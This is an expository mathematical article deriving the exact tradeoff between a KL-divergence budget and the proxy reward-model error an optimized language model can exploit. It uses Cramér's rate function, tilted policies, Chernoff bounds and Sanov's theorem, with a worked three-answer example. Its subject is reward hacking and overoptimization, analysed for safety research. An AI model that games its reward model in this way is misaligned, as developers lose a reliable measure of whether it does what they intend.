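# Cramér's rate function as the exact tradeoff between a KL budget and exploitable proxy error

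## Proxy error, KL budgets and the change-of-measure inequality

Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers cannot measure helpfulness directly. They usually train a second model, a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers earn high predicted scores. The predicted score is a proxy for what the developers want. Reward models make mistakes, and strong optimization shifts a language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking, and they often tie it to Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

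The usual precaution is to keep the optimized model close to the model it started from by limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two differ. The exact amount of proxy error that optimization can still exploit under a given limit follows from Harald Cramér's theorem on how rarely the average of many random draws strays far from its expected value. The derivation starts with an inequality that holds for every optimized model, however its developers produced it.

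### Proxy error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply the "gold" scores. They trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on its labels and used those as proxies. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

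A policy is a probability distribution over outputs, which for a language model are answers to a prompt. (With many prompts, an output can be defined as a prompt together with its answer, and the KL divergence is then an average over prompts.) The reference policy, P, is the distribution before optimization, and Q is the distribution afterwards. The proxy error, X, is an output's proxy score minus its true value, so it is positive when the proxy score is too high.

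What matters is how the average error changes between P and Q. A proxy that overrates every output by the same amount may have a large error, but it does no harm, because it ranks the outputs exactly as the true value does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point and suggests subtracting the error that the base model already has. Write μ for the average of X under P. The quantity to bound is then

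E_Q[X] − μ,

where E_Q means the average under Q. This rise is also the part of the proxy's improvement that isn't real. If the average proxy score goes up by 3 and the average error by 2, the true value has gone up by only 1. Had the error gone up by 4, the true value would have fallen.

The KL budget K is the largest KL divergence from P that the policy may have. The exploitable error, ε(K), is the largest rise in average error that any policy within the budget can reach. Training maximizes the proxy, and as Wahi notes, the policy with the highest proxy score is generally not the one with the highest error, since the true value varies too. A trained policy within the budget may therefore raise average error by much less than ε(K), but it cannot raise it by more.

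### Why KL divergence

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)].

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. OpenAI, in a post on Goodhart's law, treats it as a measure of how much optimization has taken place, and gives the example of drawing outputs from P until one falls in a chosen set, then keeping that one. The KL divergence of this procedure is minus the log of the set's probability under P. Selecting for a one-in-a-hundred property therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and a one-in-seven property gives about 1.95.

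Making a one-in-a-hundred output certain takes 4.6 nats of KL divergence, while removing it takes only about 0.01. This asymmetry is useful because the worry is that rare, badly overrated outputs will become common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the KL penalty in training similarly, as a penalty for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

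KL is also used for practical reasons. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain that the common training objective is the average reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, and that the divergence is a rough gauge of how much of the base model's general ability survives. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call a preset divergence budget the consensus recipe against overoptimization. The choice of KL is partly habit, though. When a LessWrong reader asked under the post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* why the 2022 experiments had used KL, the reply was that earlier work had used it, and that KL puts a hard constraint on how far the logits (the raw scores behind a model's probabilities) can move. The claim about logits seems too strong, because removing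 an output that has probability 0.01 sends its logit to minus infinity but adds only about 0.01 nats of KL.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that, for a comparable amount of optimization, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. They point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

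Wahi gives a minimal example of this. Three outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, and the proxy overrates only the second, by 1, so the average error starts at 1/3. Changing the probabilities to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which favours the first output, gives a divergence of 0.28 nats and lowers the average error to 0.15. Changing them to (1/3, 0.4, 4/15), which slightly favours the second, gives a divergence of only 0.013 nats but raises the average error to 0.4. A policy's divergence therefore gives only an upper bound on how much error it has exploited.

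### The cumulant generating function and the tilted policy

How high the cap must be depends on how the error is spread out under P. A proxy with many small errors and a proxy with a few enormous ones can have the same average error, yet the second leaves much more for an optimizer to find. The cumulant generating function records the whole spread. For a positive number λ,

Λ(λ) = log E_P[exp(λ(X − μ))].

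The exponential gives extra weight to outputs with large errors, and λ sets how much. Near λ = 0, all outputs count about equally and Λ is close to zero. As λ grows, the outputs with the largest errors dominate the average. Λ is convex and never negative, and for some distributions it is infinite.

The tilted policy applies the same weights to the outputs themselves:

P_λ = P · exp(λX) / E_P[exp(λX)].

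This distribution multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its error, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The tilt parameter is λ. The same form appears in training, with the reward in place of the error. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give it as the policy that maximizes their penalized objective, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives it as the solution for a fixed KL budget.

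### The inequality

The link between KL divergence and exponential averages is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For a bounded function f of the outputs,

log E_P[exp(f)] = sup over Q of { E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) },

where "sup" (supremum) means the least upper bound, here over all policies Q. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the case of finitely many outputs to Solomon Kullback and the general case to Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) pairs it with a variational principle that J. Willard Gibbs published in 1902. One can also turn the formula round so that the KL divergence stands alone on the left and the supremum runs over functions. Agrawal and Horel (2021), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, start from that version, and credit it to Donsker and Varadhan (1976).

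For proxy error, put f = λ(X − μ). The proof that Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2015), in *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics*, give then takes a few lines. Split the log ratio between Q and P by way of the tilted policy:

log(Q/P) = log(Q/P_λ) + log(P_λ/P).

By the definition of the tilted policy, the last term equals λ(X − μ) − Λ(λ). Average everything under Q:

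KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_λ) + λ(E_Q[X] − μ) − Λ(λ).

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping KL(Q‖P_λ) can only make the right-hand side smaller. If Q is within the budget, the left-hand side is at most K. Rearranging gives, for every λ > 0,

E_Q[X] − μ ≤ (K + Λ(λ)) / λ.

This is the change-of-measure inequality, so called because it replaces an average under Q, which may not be known in advance, with an average under P. *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives the general version more quickly by moving a logarithm outside an average (Jensen's inequality), but the longer proof shows what is discarded.

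The first term on the right-hand side, K/λ, comes from the budget and shrinks as λ grows. The second, Λ(λ)/λ, comes from the error's distribution under the reference policy and grows with λ, because a larger λ puts more weight on the outputs with the largest errors. The bound depends only on the budget and the reference policy's errors, not on the optimizer. Where Λ(λ) is infinite, the inequality still holds, but the bound is infinite and so places no limit on the error.

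Each choice of λ gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are loose. A very small λ makes K/λ enormous. A very large λ pushes Λ(λ)/λ up towards the largest error of any output minus μ, which is a trivial bound because an average cannot exceed the maximum. For a particular policy Q, the slack is exactly the unused budget, K − KL(Q‖P), plus the term discarded in the proof, KL(Q‖P_λ), all divided by λ.

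The inequality was developed outside reward modeling. Dupuis and colleagues studied how wrong an average can be when one computes it from a convenient model P instead of the true model Q. In *How biased is your model?*, Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017) then looked for the largest such mistake over every Q within a fixed KL divergence of P. ε(K) is defined as this maximum, with the rise in proxy error as the mistake. Aouad and colleagues apply the same inequality to the true reward instead of the error to bound how much a policy can gain from a given budget.

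### Three answers

A small example makes the numbers concrete. Suppose the reference policy gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mildly overrated | 0.09 | 1 |
| Badly overrated | 0.01 | 5 |

The mean error is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.14. Suppose the KL budget is 1.95 nats, which is the KL divergence produced by conditioning on a property that has probability 1/7.

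Take λ = 0.5. The average of exp(0.5X) under the reference policy is 0.90 + 0.09 × 1.649 + 0.01 × 12.18, or about 1.170. Its logarithm is 0.157, and subtracting λμ = 0.07 leaves Λ(0.5) ≈ 0.087. The rise in average error is therefore at most (1.95 + 0.087)/0.5 ≈ 4.07, and the mean error at most 4.21. That is a weak guarantee when no answer has an error above 5. Other values of λ do better or worse:

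| λ | K/λ | Λ(λ)/λ | Bound on mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.50 | 0.02 | 19.66 |
| 0.5 | 3.90 | 0.17 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2.56 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 3.94 | 4.47 |

Wahi derives a simpler limit from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that needs only the width of the interval containing all the errors. The rise is at most that width times √(K/2), which here is 5 × √0.975 ≈ 4.94. That would allow a mean error of 5.08, which is higher than the worst answer's error. Even the weak bound at λ = 0.5 is tighter than this limit, which ignores the worst answer's starting probability of one in a hundred.

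One candidate policy gives the badly overrated answer half the time and splits the other half between the remaining two in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.61 nats, which is within the budget, and its mean error is 2.55. The bound at λ = 0.5 exceeds that error by 1.67. Unused budget accounts for 0.67 of the gap, and the remaining 1.00 comes from the distance between the candidate and the tilted policy for λ = 0.5. That tilted policy has probabilities of about 0.77, 0.13 and 0.10, and its divergence from the reference policy is only 0.17 nats, well below the budget.

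The largest mean error within a KL budget of 1.95 nats is therefore between 2.55 and 3.68. This leaves open how far a better choice of λ can lower the upper bound, and whether any policy attains the resulting bound.

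## The best choice of tilt and the exact price of error

In the three-answer example, the bound on the mean error was 4.21 at λ = 0.5 and 3.68 at λ = 2. The change-of-measure inequality holds at every positive λ, so the smallest bound over all of them also holds. Except in some unusual cases, this bound is tight, because some policy within the budget has exactly that mean error.

### The least divergence for a given rise

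Suppose that a policy raises the average error by x, so that x = E_Q[X] − μ, and that x is positive. Put the policy's own divergence in place of the budget K, multiply the inequality by λ and rearrange:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ λx − Λ(λ).

The left-hand side does not depend on λ. The divergence is a single number that is at least as large as the right-hand side at every λ, so it is also at least as large as the supremum:

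KL(Q‖P) ≥ Λ*(x), where Λ*(x) = sup over λ > 0 of { λx − Λ(λ) }.

Λ* is the Legendre transform of Λ and the rate function in Cramér's theorem on averages of many draws. (Allowing negative λ would change nothing for positive x, because Λ is never negative and λx − Λ(λ) would therefore be negative.) A policy that raises the average error by x therefore has a divergence of at least Λ*(x), whatever else it does to the outputs. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) proves the inequality this way and then inverts it.

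Inverting it takes one more line. The statement that x ≤ (K + Λ(λ))/λ for every λ is the same as the statement that λx − Λ(λ) ≤ K for every λ, and that is the same as Λ*(x) ≤ K. So the smallest of all the bounds,

inf over λ > 0 of (K + Λ(λ))/λ,

is the largest x for which Λ*(x) ≤ K. ("Inf", or infimum, is the greatest lower bound, the counterpart of the supremum.) Given a rise in error, Λ* returns the least divergence that could produce it. Its inverse takes a divergence and returns the largest rise.

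The Legendre transform Λ*(x) can be read off a graph of Λ(λ) against λ. The definition of Λ subtracts the mean, so the curve leaves the origin with slope zero and bends upwards. A straight line from the origin with slope x has height λx at each λ, so the vertical gap between the line and the curve is λx − Λ(λ), and Λ*(x) is the widest gap. It occurs where the curve is as steep as the line, which is where Λ′(λ) = x.

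The same plot also shows the inverse. A line from height −K on the vertical axis to a point on the curve has slope (K + Λ(λ))/λ, which is the bound at that λ. As the point moves right along the curve, the slope falls to a minimum where the line is tangent to the curve, then rises. *Quantum Robustness via Sandwiched Rényi Divergences* (Rey-Bellet, 2026) describes the worst case as the slope of this tangent. In the three-answer example, the tangent from −1.95 touches the curve very close to λ = 1, at height 0.83, and its slope is 2.78.

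### The tilted policy reaches the bound

So far we have shown only that ε(K) is at most the infimum. For a given policy Q, the slack in the inequality is the unused budget plus KL(Q‖P_λ), all divided by λ. Both terms vanish if Q is the tilted policy P_λ and its divergence equals the budget. We still need to calculate the gain and divergence of a tilted policy.

The gain comes from differentiating Λ:

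Λ′(λ) = E_P[(X − μ) exp(λ(X − μ))] / E_P[exp(λ(X − μ))].

The right-hand side is the average of X − μ under the tilted policy, because its weights are proportional to exp(λX). So the tilted policy raises the average error by exactly Λ′(λ).

For the cost, recall that the log ratio of P_λ to P is λ(X − μ) − Λ(λ). Averaging it under the tilted policy gives

KL(P_λ‖P) = λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ).

No other policy does better for the same divergence. Take any policy Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ KL(P_λ‖P), and let x be its rise in average error. The identity behind the change-of-measure inequality was KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P_λ) + λx − Λ(λ). Substituting both expressions gives

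x ≤ Λ′(λ) − KL(Q‖P_λ)/λ.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is the tilted policy. The tilted policy therefore has the largest error at its level of divergence, and no other policy matches it. It follows that

ε(K) = inf over λ > 0 of (K + Λ(λ))/λ.

For a given budget K, ε(K) is the value of Λ′(λ) at the λ ≥ 0 where the KL divergence, λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), equals K. There is only one such λ, because the divergence is zero at λ = 0 and increases with λ. Its derivative is λΛ″(λ), and Λ″(λ) is the variance of the error under the tilted policy, which is positive unless every output has the same error.

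This recipe can fail in two ways. For some errors with an exponential tail, even the most strongly tilted policy uses less KL than the budget allows, and policies can then approach the infimum without attaining it. If Λ is infinite at every positive λ, the infimum is also infinite. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) derives the worst case when the usual tilted solution is not available, a situation their earlier paper had excluded by assumption.

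### The three answers again

At λ = 1, the weights for the three answers are 0.90, 0.09 × 2.718 and 0.01 × 148.4, which add up to 2.629. Dividing by this total gives tilted probabilities of about 0.34 for the ordinary answer, 0.09 for the mildly overrated one and 0.56 for the badly overrated one. The mean error, calculated from the unrounded probabilities, is 2.92, which is 2.78 above the original mean of 0.14. Since Λ(1) = log 2.629 − 0.14 ≈ 0.83, the divergence is 2.78 − 0.83 = 1.95 nats, which is the whole budget. The largest mean error within the budget is therefore 2.92, between the earlier bounds of 2.55 and 3.68.

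Other values of λ trace out the rest of the frontier:

| λ | Tilted probabilities | Mean error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77, 0.13, 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.59, 0.13, 0.28 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.34, 0.09, 0.56 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.93 | 4.68 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 0.004, 0.003, 0.993 | 4.97 | 4.53 |

The frontier ends at log 100, or about 4.61 nats, where the badly overrated answer has probability 1 and the mean error is 5. A larger budget does not increase the mean error further.

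The candidate policy that gave the badly overrated answer half the time had a mean error of 2.55 at 1.61 nats. The largest mean error possible at that divergence is 2.57, so the candidate fell short of 2.92 mainly because it left about 0.34 nats of the budget unused.

Filtering is much less efficient than tilting. Suppose a filter keeps the one output in seven with the largest errors, which includes every overrated answer and a random few of the ordinary ones. After filtering, the answers with errors of 0, 1 and 5 have probabilities 0.30, 0.63 and 0.07, so the mean error is 0.98. The divergence is 1.03 nats, which is less than log 7 because choosing at random among ordinary answers does not change what those answers are. A tilted policy with the same divergence would reach a mean error of 1.91. The filter keeps every answer with an error of 1 or 5, so their relative probabilities stay the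 same, whereas the tilted policy, with λ at about 0.825, multiplies the probability of an error of 5 relative to an error of 1 by about 27.

Tarbouriech and colleagues use the bound for a different kind of filter, in which a reinforcement-learning agent unsure of its actions' rewards learns that one action is optimal. Learning a fact that had probability p shifts the agent's beliefs about the reward by at most log(1/p) nats of KL divergence, so that action's expected reward can rise by at most the inverse of Λ* at log(1/p).

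The example also illustrates an identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove for reward. Averaging the same log ratio under P instead of P_λ shows that Λ(λ) equals KL(P‖P_λ), the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The tilted policy's gain is therefore the sum of the two divergences (the Jeffreys divergence) divided by λ. At λ = 1, the gain is 1.95 + 0.83 = 2.78.

### What an extra nat buys

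For a fixed λ, the bound (K + Λ(λ))/λ is a straight line in K with slope 1/λ. ε is the lower edge of all these lines, and the lower edge of a family of straight lines is always concave. At each budget ε touches the line for the optimal λ, so it has the same slope:

ε′(K) = 1/λ.

Differentiating along the tilted policies gives the same answer. As λ increases, the gain grows at rate Λ″(λ) and the KL divergence at rate λΛ″(λ), so the gain grows at rate 1/λ with respect to KL.

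In the three-answer example, extra KL can raise the error at a rate of 2 per nat when the policy has used 0.17 nats, 1 per nat at 1.95 nats, and 0.5 per nat at 4.53 nats. The first nats can therefore add the most error. Halving the budget from 1.95 to 0.975 nats lowers the largest rise in error only from 2.78 to 1.70. Because exploitable error is concave in the budget, halving the budget always leaves at least half of that error.

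Training usually penalizes divergence instead of capping it. An optimizer that maximized the average error minus β times the KL divergence would end at the tilted policy with λ = 1/β. It would stop where the slope of ε equals β, because beyond that point the penalty for more divergence would exceed the added error. Real training maximizes the proxy, so its penalty coefficient is the slope of the corresponding curve for proxy score, and we cannot tell from that coefficient alone how much error another nat could add.

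### Why no better bound exists

The tilted policies show that Λ* is the best possible lower bound on KL divergence for every rise in the average that they attain. Agrawal and Horel prove optimality by convex duality, without constructing a worst policy, and their argument covers a family of divergences that includes KL. For each rise x, they define the optimal lower bound as the smallest divergence of any distribution that raises the average by exactly x. Their Theorem 5.1.11 shows that this bound equals the Legendre transform of a generalized cumulant generating function. For KL, that function is the ordinary Λ.

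The theorem holds inside the range of rises that have a finite divergence, but it can fail at the two ends. Their example uses total variation distance, the sum of the absolute changes in probability, for a number spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, with the endpoints excluded. Moving its mean to any value below 1/2 requires a distance of at most 2. No distribution on that open interval has a mean of exactly 1/2, so the divergence required there is infinite, while the Legendre transform stays finite. For KL and bounded errors, they prove that the theorem also holds at the ends. Even a failure only at an end would not affect ε(K) for a positive budget, because policies could still come arbitrarily close to that end.

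Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that every policy that raises average error by x has a divergence of at least L(x), where L is convex and satisfies a mild continuity condition. As a corollary of the theorem, Agrawal and Horel show that this guarantee holds if and only if Λ is no larger than the Legendre transform of L. Any proof of such a guarantee therefore also proves a bound on Λ.

For the chi-squared divergence, the average under P of (Q/P − 1)², the theorem gives the classical Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, by which the divergence is at least x² divided by the variance of X under P. A cap on chi-squared divergence would thus control exploitable error through the variance alone, whereas a cap on KL does so only if exponential averages are finite, which is a much stronger condition on the tail.

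By Corollary 5.1.17, a non-trivial lower bound on KL in terms of the absolute change in the average, |E_Q[X] − μ|, exists exactly when Λ is finite on an open interval around zero. The interval must include both sides of zero because the values of Λ at positive λ bound how far a policy can push the average up, and those at negative λ bound how far it can push the average down.

Exploitation only pushes the error up, so Λ only has to be finite at some positive λ. Convexity then makes it finite at every smaller positive λ. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) states a similar one-sided result. It compares the smallest expected loss that a decision-maker can reach under two distributions, and needs an upper bound on the cumulant generating function only for λ between zero and some positive limit. A proxy may therefore underrate some good outputs so severely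 that Λ is infinite for every negative λ, and ε(K) can still be finite as long as the average error exists.

The two directions can differ greatly even when both are finite. In the three-answer example, 1.95 nats can raise the mean error by 2.78 but lower it by only 0.14, since no answer has an error below zero. That 0.14 reduction removes all the error and takes only 0.11 nats.

### Many prompts, one average budget

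The KL budget usually limits an average over prompts, and some prompts may invite far more proxy error than others. Write μ_s for the average error on prompt s under the reference policy, and Λ_s for the cumulant generating function of the error on that prompt, measured from μ_s. The change-of-measure inequality applies to each prompt separately. Use the same λ for all of them and average:

average rise in error ≤ (K + Λ̄(λ))/λ,

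where Λ̄ is the average of the Λ_s over prompts and K is the budget for the average divergence.

Tilting the answers to every prompt by the same λ turns each of the separate inequalities into an equality. With the λ that uses up the budget, the average is an equality as well, so the exact curve is

ε(K) = inf over λ > 0 of (K + Λ̄(λ))/λ.

A shared λ is optimal because 1/λ is the error added per extra nat of divergence. If this rate differed between two prompts, moving a little divergence from the prompt with the lower rate to the other would raise the total error. The training objective that Monteiro Paes and colleagues study has the same structure. A single KL penalty covers all prompts, so the solution tilts the answers to every prompt with the same strength, though the resulting divergences still vary from prompt to prompt.

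Suppose that half of all prompts have the three answers above and that the proxy makes no errors on the other half. An average budget of 0.975 nats lets an optimizer concentrate its divergence where the proxy is weakest, so the worst policy uses 1.95 nats on each prompt in the first half and none on the rest. The error rises by 2.78 on the first half and by 1.39 on average over all prompts. If the developers instead capped the divergence at 0.975 nats on every prompt, the average error could rise by at most 0.85.

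A simpler calculation pools the errors from all prompts into one distribution and computes a single Λ from it. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, so the pooled Λ is at least Λ̄ at every λ. The pooled bound is therefore valid but looser. In the last example it allows a rise of 1.47 instead of 1.39.

The difference can be much larger in relative terms. For example, a proxy might overrate every answer to half of the prompts by 1 and make no errors on the rest. The errors within each prompt are all equal, so every Λ_s is zero, and so is the exploitable error. The pooled errors are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and with a budget of 0.1 nats the pooled bound allows a rise of about 0.22. A policy could achieve that rise only by making the overrated prompts more common, but training a model does not change what users ask.

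### The same formula in other fields

Engineers, economists and statisticians also arrived at ε(K) by studying model error, with P as their best available model. Rey-Bellet traces the KL version to the economists Hansen and Sargent and to Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000) in robust control, the design of controllers that still work when the model of the system is inaccurate. In finance, Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu (2014) used the same quantity to measure risk when the model may be wrong.

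Breuer and Csiszár call it distribution model risk. A bank uses past data to estimate the distribution of the factors that drive a portfolio's value, then computes the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen radius of that estimate. The loss corresponds to the proxy error, and the radius to the KL budget. The bank has to set the radius by judgement, making it larger when it is less certain of its model. Developers of a language model, by contrast, can estimate their policy's divergence from samples. They also face an optimizer that pushes towards high scores, while a bank's model may be wrong in a harmless direction.

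Distributionally robust optimization goes further and chooses the decision with the best worst case. *What's in a ball?* (2015), which compares ways of defining the set of alternative models, calls KL the most popular divergence in the robustness literature. *Decision–Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to Bayesian statistics. It lets the posterior distribution move within a KL ball and finds the worst expected loss by reweighting posterior samples exponentially, which is the tilted policy in sample form. The paper tests the method on a brain-connectivity network and the social networks of villages in Karnataka, India.

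Rey-Bellet notes that the worst-case average is what finance calls a coherent risk measure. Such a measure has four properties, including subadditivity, which means that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. So if a developer averages two proxy reward models, the exploitable error of the combination is at most the average of their separate exploitable errors at the same budget. It can be much smaller when the two proxies overrate different outputs, because no single policy can then fully exploit both. Rey-Bellet studies quantum states, for which the worst case over a KL ball has the same formula and equals the worst case for an ordinary random variable with a suitable distribution.

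Breuer and Csiszár also mention an objection to KL balls. A distribution that gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under P has infinite divergence from P, so the ball excludes it, however plausible it is. This is a problem for a bank whose model wrongly rules out an event. It matters less for a language model, which usually gives every possible answer positive probability.

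## What the rate function says about rare averages

Λ*(x) is the least KL divergence at which a policy can raise the average error by x. It also determines how unlikely that increase is without optimization. If we draw n answers independently from the reference policy, their average error is usually near μ, and the probability that it reaches μ + x shrinks like exp(−nΛ*(x)) as n grows. In the three-answer example, raising the mean error from 0.14 to 2.92 takes 1.95 nats, so a sample of n answers has a mean error of 2.92 or more with a probability of roughly exp(−1.95n).

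### Cramér's theorem

Cramér came to the problem from insurance. A company that pays n independent claims needs to know how likely the total is to ruin it. The total is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, but the approximation is reliable only for deviations of order √n from the expected total, and an insurer worries about deviations of order n.

The example with three answers shows how badly a normal approximation can fail that far from the mean. The error has a variance of 0.32 under the reference policy. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would give a sample mean of 2.92 a probability of roughly exp(−12n). This is far too small because the approximation doesn't account for the one answer in a hundred with an error of 5.

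Cramér published the solution in French in 1938, and Hugo Touchette translated it as *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018). For x up to some limit, the probability that the average of n draws exceeds its mean by more than x is

exp(−nΛ*(x)) · (1/√n) · [b₀ + b₁/n + …],

where the coefficients b₀, b₁ and so on depend on x but not on n. Cramér wrote the exponent in the form λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), with λ chosen so that the tilted mean equals the target. That is the KL divergence of the tilted policy. His proof also runs through the tilted distribution, a device for which he cited a 1932 paper by F. Esscher on insurance risk. Under the tilted distribution the target average is no longer rare, so the normal approximation works there, and Cramér then converted the result back to the original distribution.

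He assumed that the average of exp(λX) is finite for all λ in some interval around zero, and that the distribution has a continuous part. The three answers fail the second condition. Touchette notes that the modern form of the theorem does without it. That form keeps only the exponent:

(1/n) · log Prob(average error ≥ μ + x) → −Λ*(x) as n → ∞.

Convergence to the rate function is slow enough to matter. The probability that the errors of twelve answers total at least 35, a mean of about 2.92, is 7.6 × 10⁻¹². Minus the log of that probability, divided by 12, is 2.13 nats per answer. With 120 answers and a total of at least 350, the figure is 1.98, and with 1,200 answers and the same mean threshold, it is 1.95.

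### Chernoff's bound

A limit gives no guarantee for any particular n. In *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, Chernoff (1952) proved a bound that holds for every n. The bound follows in a few lines from what we already know about policies.

Start with a single draw. Let A be the event that the error exceeds μ by at least x, and let Q be the reference policy conditioned on A. As with any such selection, the divergence of Q is −log P(A). Every output of Q has an error of at least μ + x, so Q raises the average error by at least x, and no policy with that gain can have a divergence below Λ*(x). Therefore

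−log P(A) ≥ Λ*(x), or P(A) ≤ exp(−Λ*(x)).

For n draws, treat the whole batch as one output and the total error as its error. The draws are independent, so the exponential average of the total is a product of n equal factors, and its cumulant generating function is nΛ(λ). The least divergence that raises the total by nx is then nΛ*(x), and the same argument gives

Prob(average error ≥ μ + x) ≤ exp(−nΛ*(x)).

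For the twelve answers, the bound is 6.9 × 10⁻¹¹, about nine times the true probability. Conditioning on the event takes a divergence of 25.6 nats, while the smallest divergence that raises the expected total to 35 is 23.4 nats. The gap of 2.2 nats grows to 3.7 at 120 draws and 4.9 at 1,200 because Cramér's factor of 1/√n adds half the log of n to the total divergence, which is almost nothing per draw.

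Most textbooks prove the bound differently. *Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)* (2026), an obituary on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the usual proof, which applies Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a level with probability at most its mean divided by that level) to the exponential of the total, then picks the best λ. Chernoff credited that argument to Herman Rubin, as Computational Complexity (2023) had noted, and Bernstein and Cramér had similar bounds before him. The Markov proof is shorter, but the proof by conditioning shows that the bound has slack because a policy that must have a high error every time needs a larger KL divergence than one that only needs a high error on average.

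The obituary gives the example of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. In 10,000 flips, the probability of at most 2,500 heads is below 10⁻¹⁸. Changing the coin's bias from 30% to 25% takes only 0.0062 nats of KL divergence per flip. Over 10,000 flips the divergence totals 62 nats, and the sharper bound exp(−nΛ*) puts the probability below 2 × 10⁻²⁷. A policy can therefore reach an average that would almost never occur by chance over many outputs, even with very little divergence per output.

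Chernoff acknowledged that Cramér's results were far more powerful than he needed. His theorem lacks their series in 1/n, but it covers discrete errors and needs finite exponential averages on only one side. He also proved that no faster exponential rate could hold in general, because for any base even slightly below exp(−Λ*(x)), the nth power eventually becomes negligible next to the true probability. If the exponential average is infinite at every positive λ, the bound is trivially 1 and ε(K) is infinite too.

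### Chernoff information

A second quantity bears Chernoff's name, and it is easy to confuse with the exponent in his bound. Chernoff wanted to compare statistical tests, in which an observer sees n outputs and has to decide which of two distributions produced them. For distributions P and Q he defined the divergence

C(P, Q) = −log min over 0 < t < 1 of Σ P^(1−t) Q^t,

where the sum runs over all outputs. Statisticians now call it the Chernoff information. Dembo and Zeitouni (1991), in *Large Deviations and Applications*, a draft chapter of what became a standard textbook, prove that the observer's lowest achievable probability of error shrinks like exp(−nC), provided that both distributions were possible at the outset.

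Chernoff information is symmetric in its two distributions. Between the reference policy and the tilted policy at λ = 1 it is 0.35 nats, whereas the KL divergence is 1.95 nats in one direction and 0.83 in the other. A cap on Chernoff information would be a poor substitute for a KL budget, because moving 1% of the probability onto the worst possible output changes Chernoff information by at most about 0.01 nats, however rare that output was before. An optimizer could therefore introduce arbitrarily large errors with almost no increase in Chernoff information.

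KL divergence also determines how quickly an auditor can tell an optimized policy Q from the reference policy P. Suppose the auditor's test must recognize Q at least 95% of the time. By Stein's lemma, which Dembo and Zeitouni also prove, the best such test mistakes P for Q with a probability that shrinks like exp(−n KL(Q‖P)), where n is the number of answers tested. If the divergence is 1.95 nats, each further answer cuts the risk of a false alarm about sevenfold in the long run. A KL budget therefore limits how far a policy can be optimized, but also how quickly this kind of test can detect the optimization.

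### Sanov's theorem

The average error is only one feature of a sample. Sanov (1957), in *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes*, studied the whole empirical distribution, which records the fraction of draws that produced each output. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that the empirical distribution falls in a given set of distributions shrinks exponentially with n, and the exponent is the smallest KL(ν‖P) of any distribution ν in the set. (Some sets with awkward boundaries are exceptions.)

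When there are finitely many possible outputs, the proof is mostly counting. Dembo and Zeitouni start from one particular sequence of n draws whose empirical distribution is ν. Its probability is

exp(−n[H(ν) + KL(ν‖P)]),

where H(ν) is the entropy of ν, the average of −log ν. Every reordering of the sequence has the same probability, and there are roughly exp(nH(ν)) of them. Multiplying the two cancels the entropy and leaves roughly exp(−n KL(ν‖P)) as the probability of drawing a sample with composition ν. The exact probability is never above this value, and is below it by at most a factor of (n + 1)^k, where k is the number of possible outputs.

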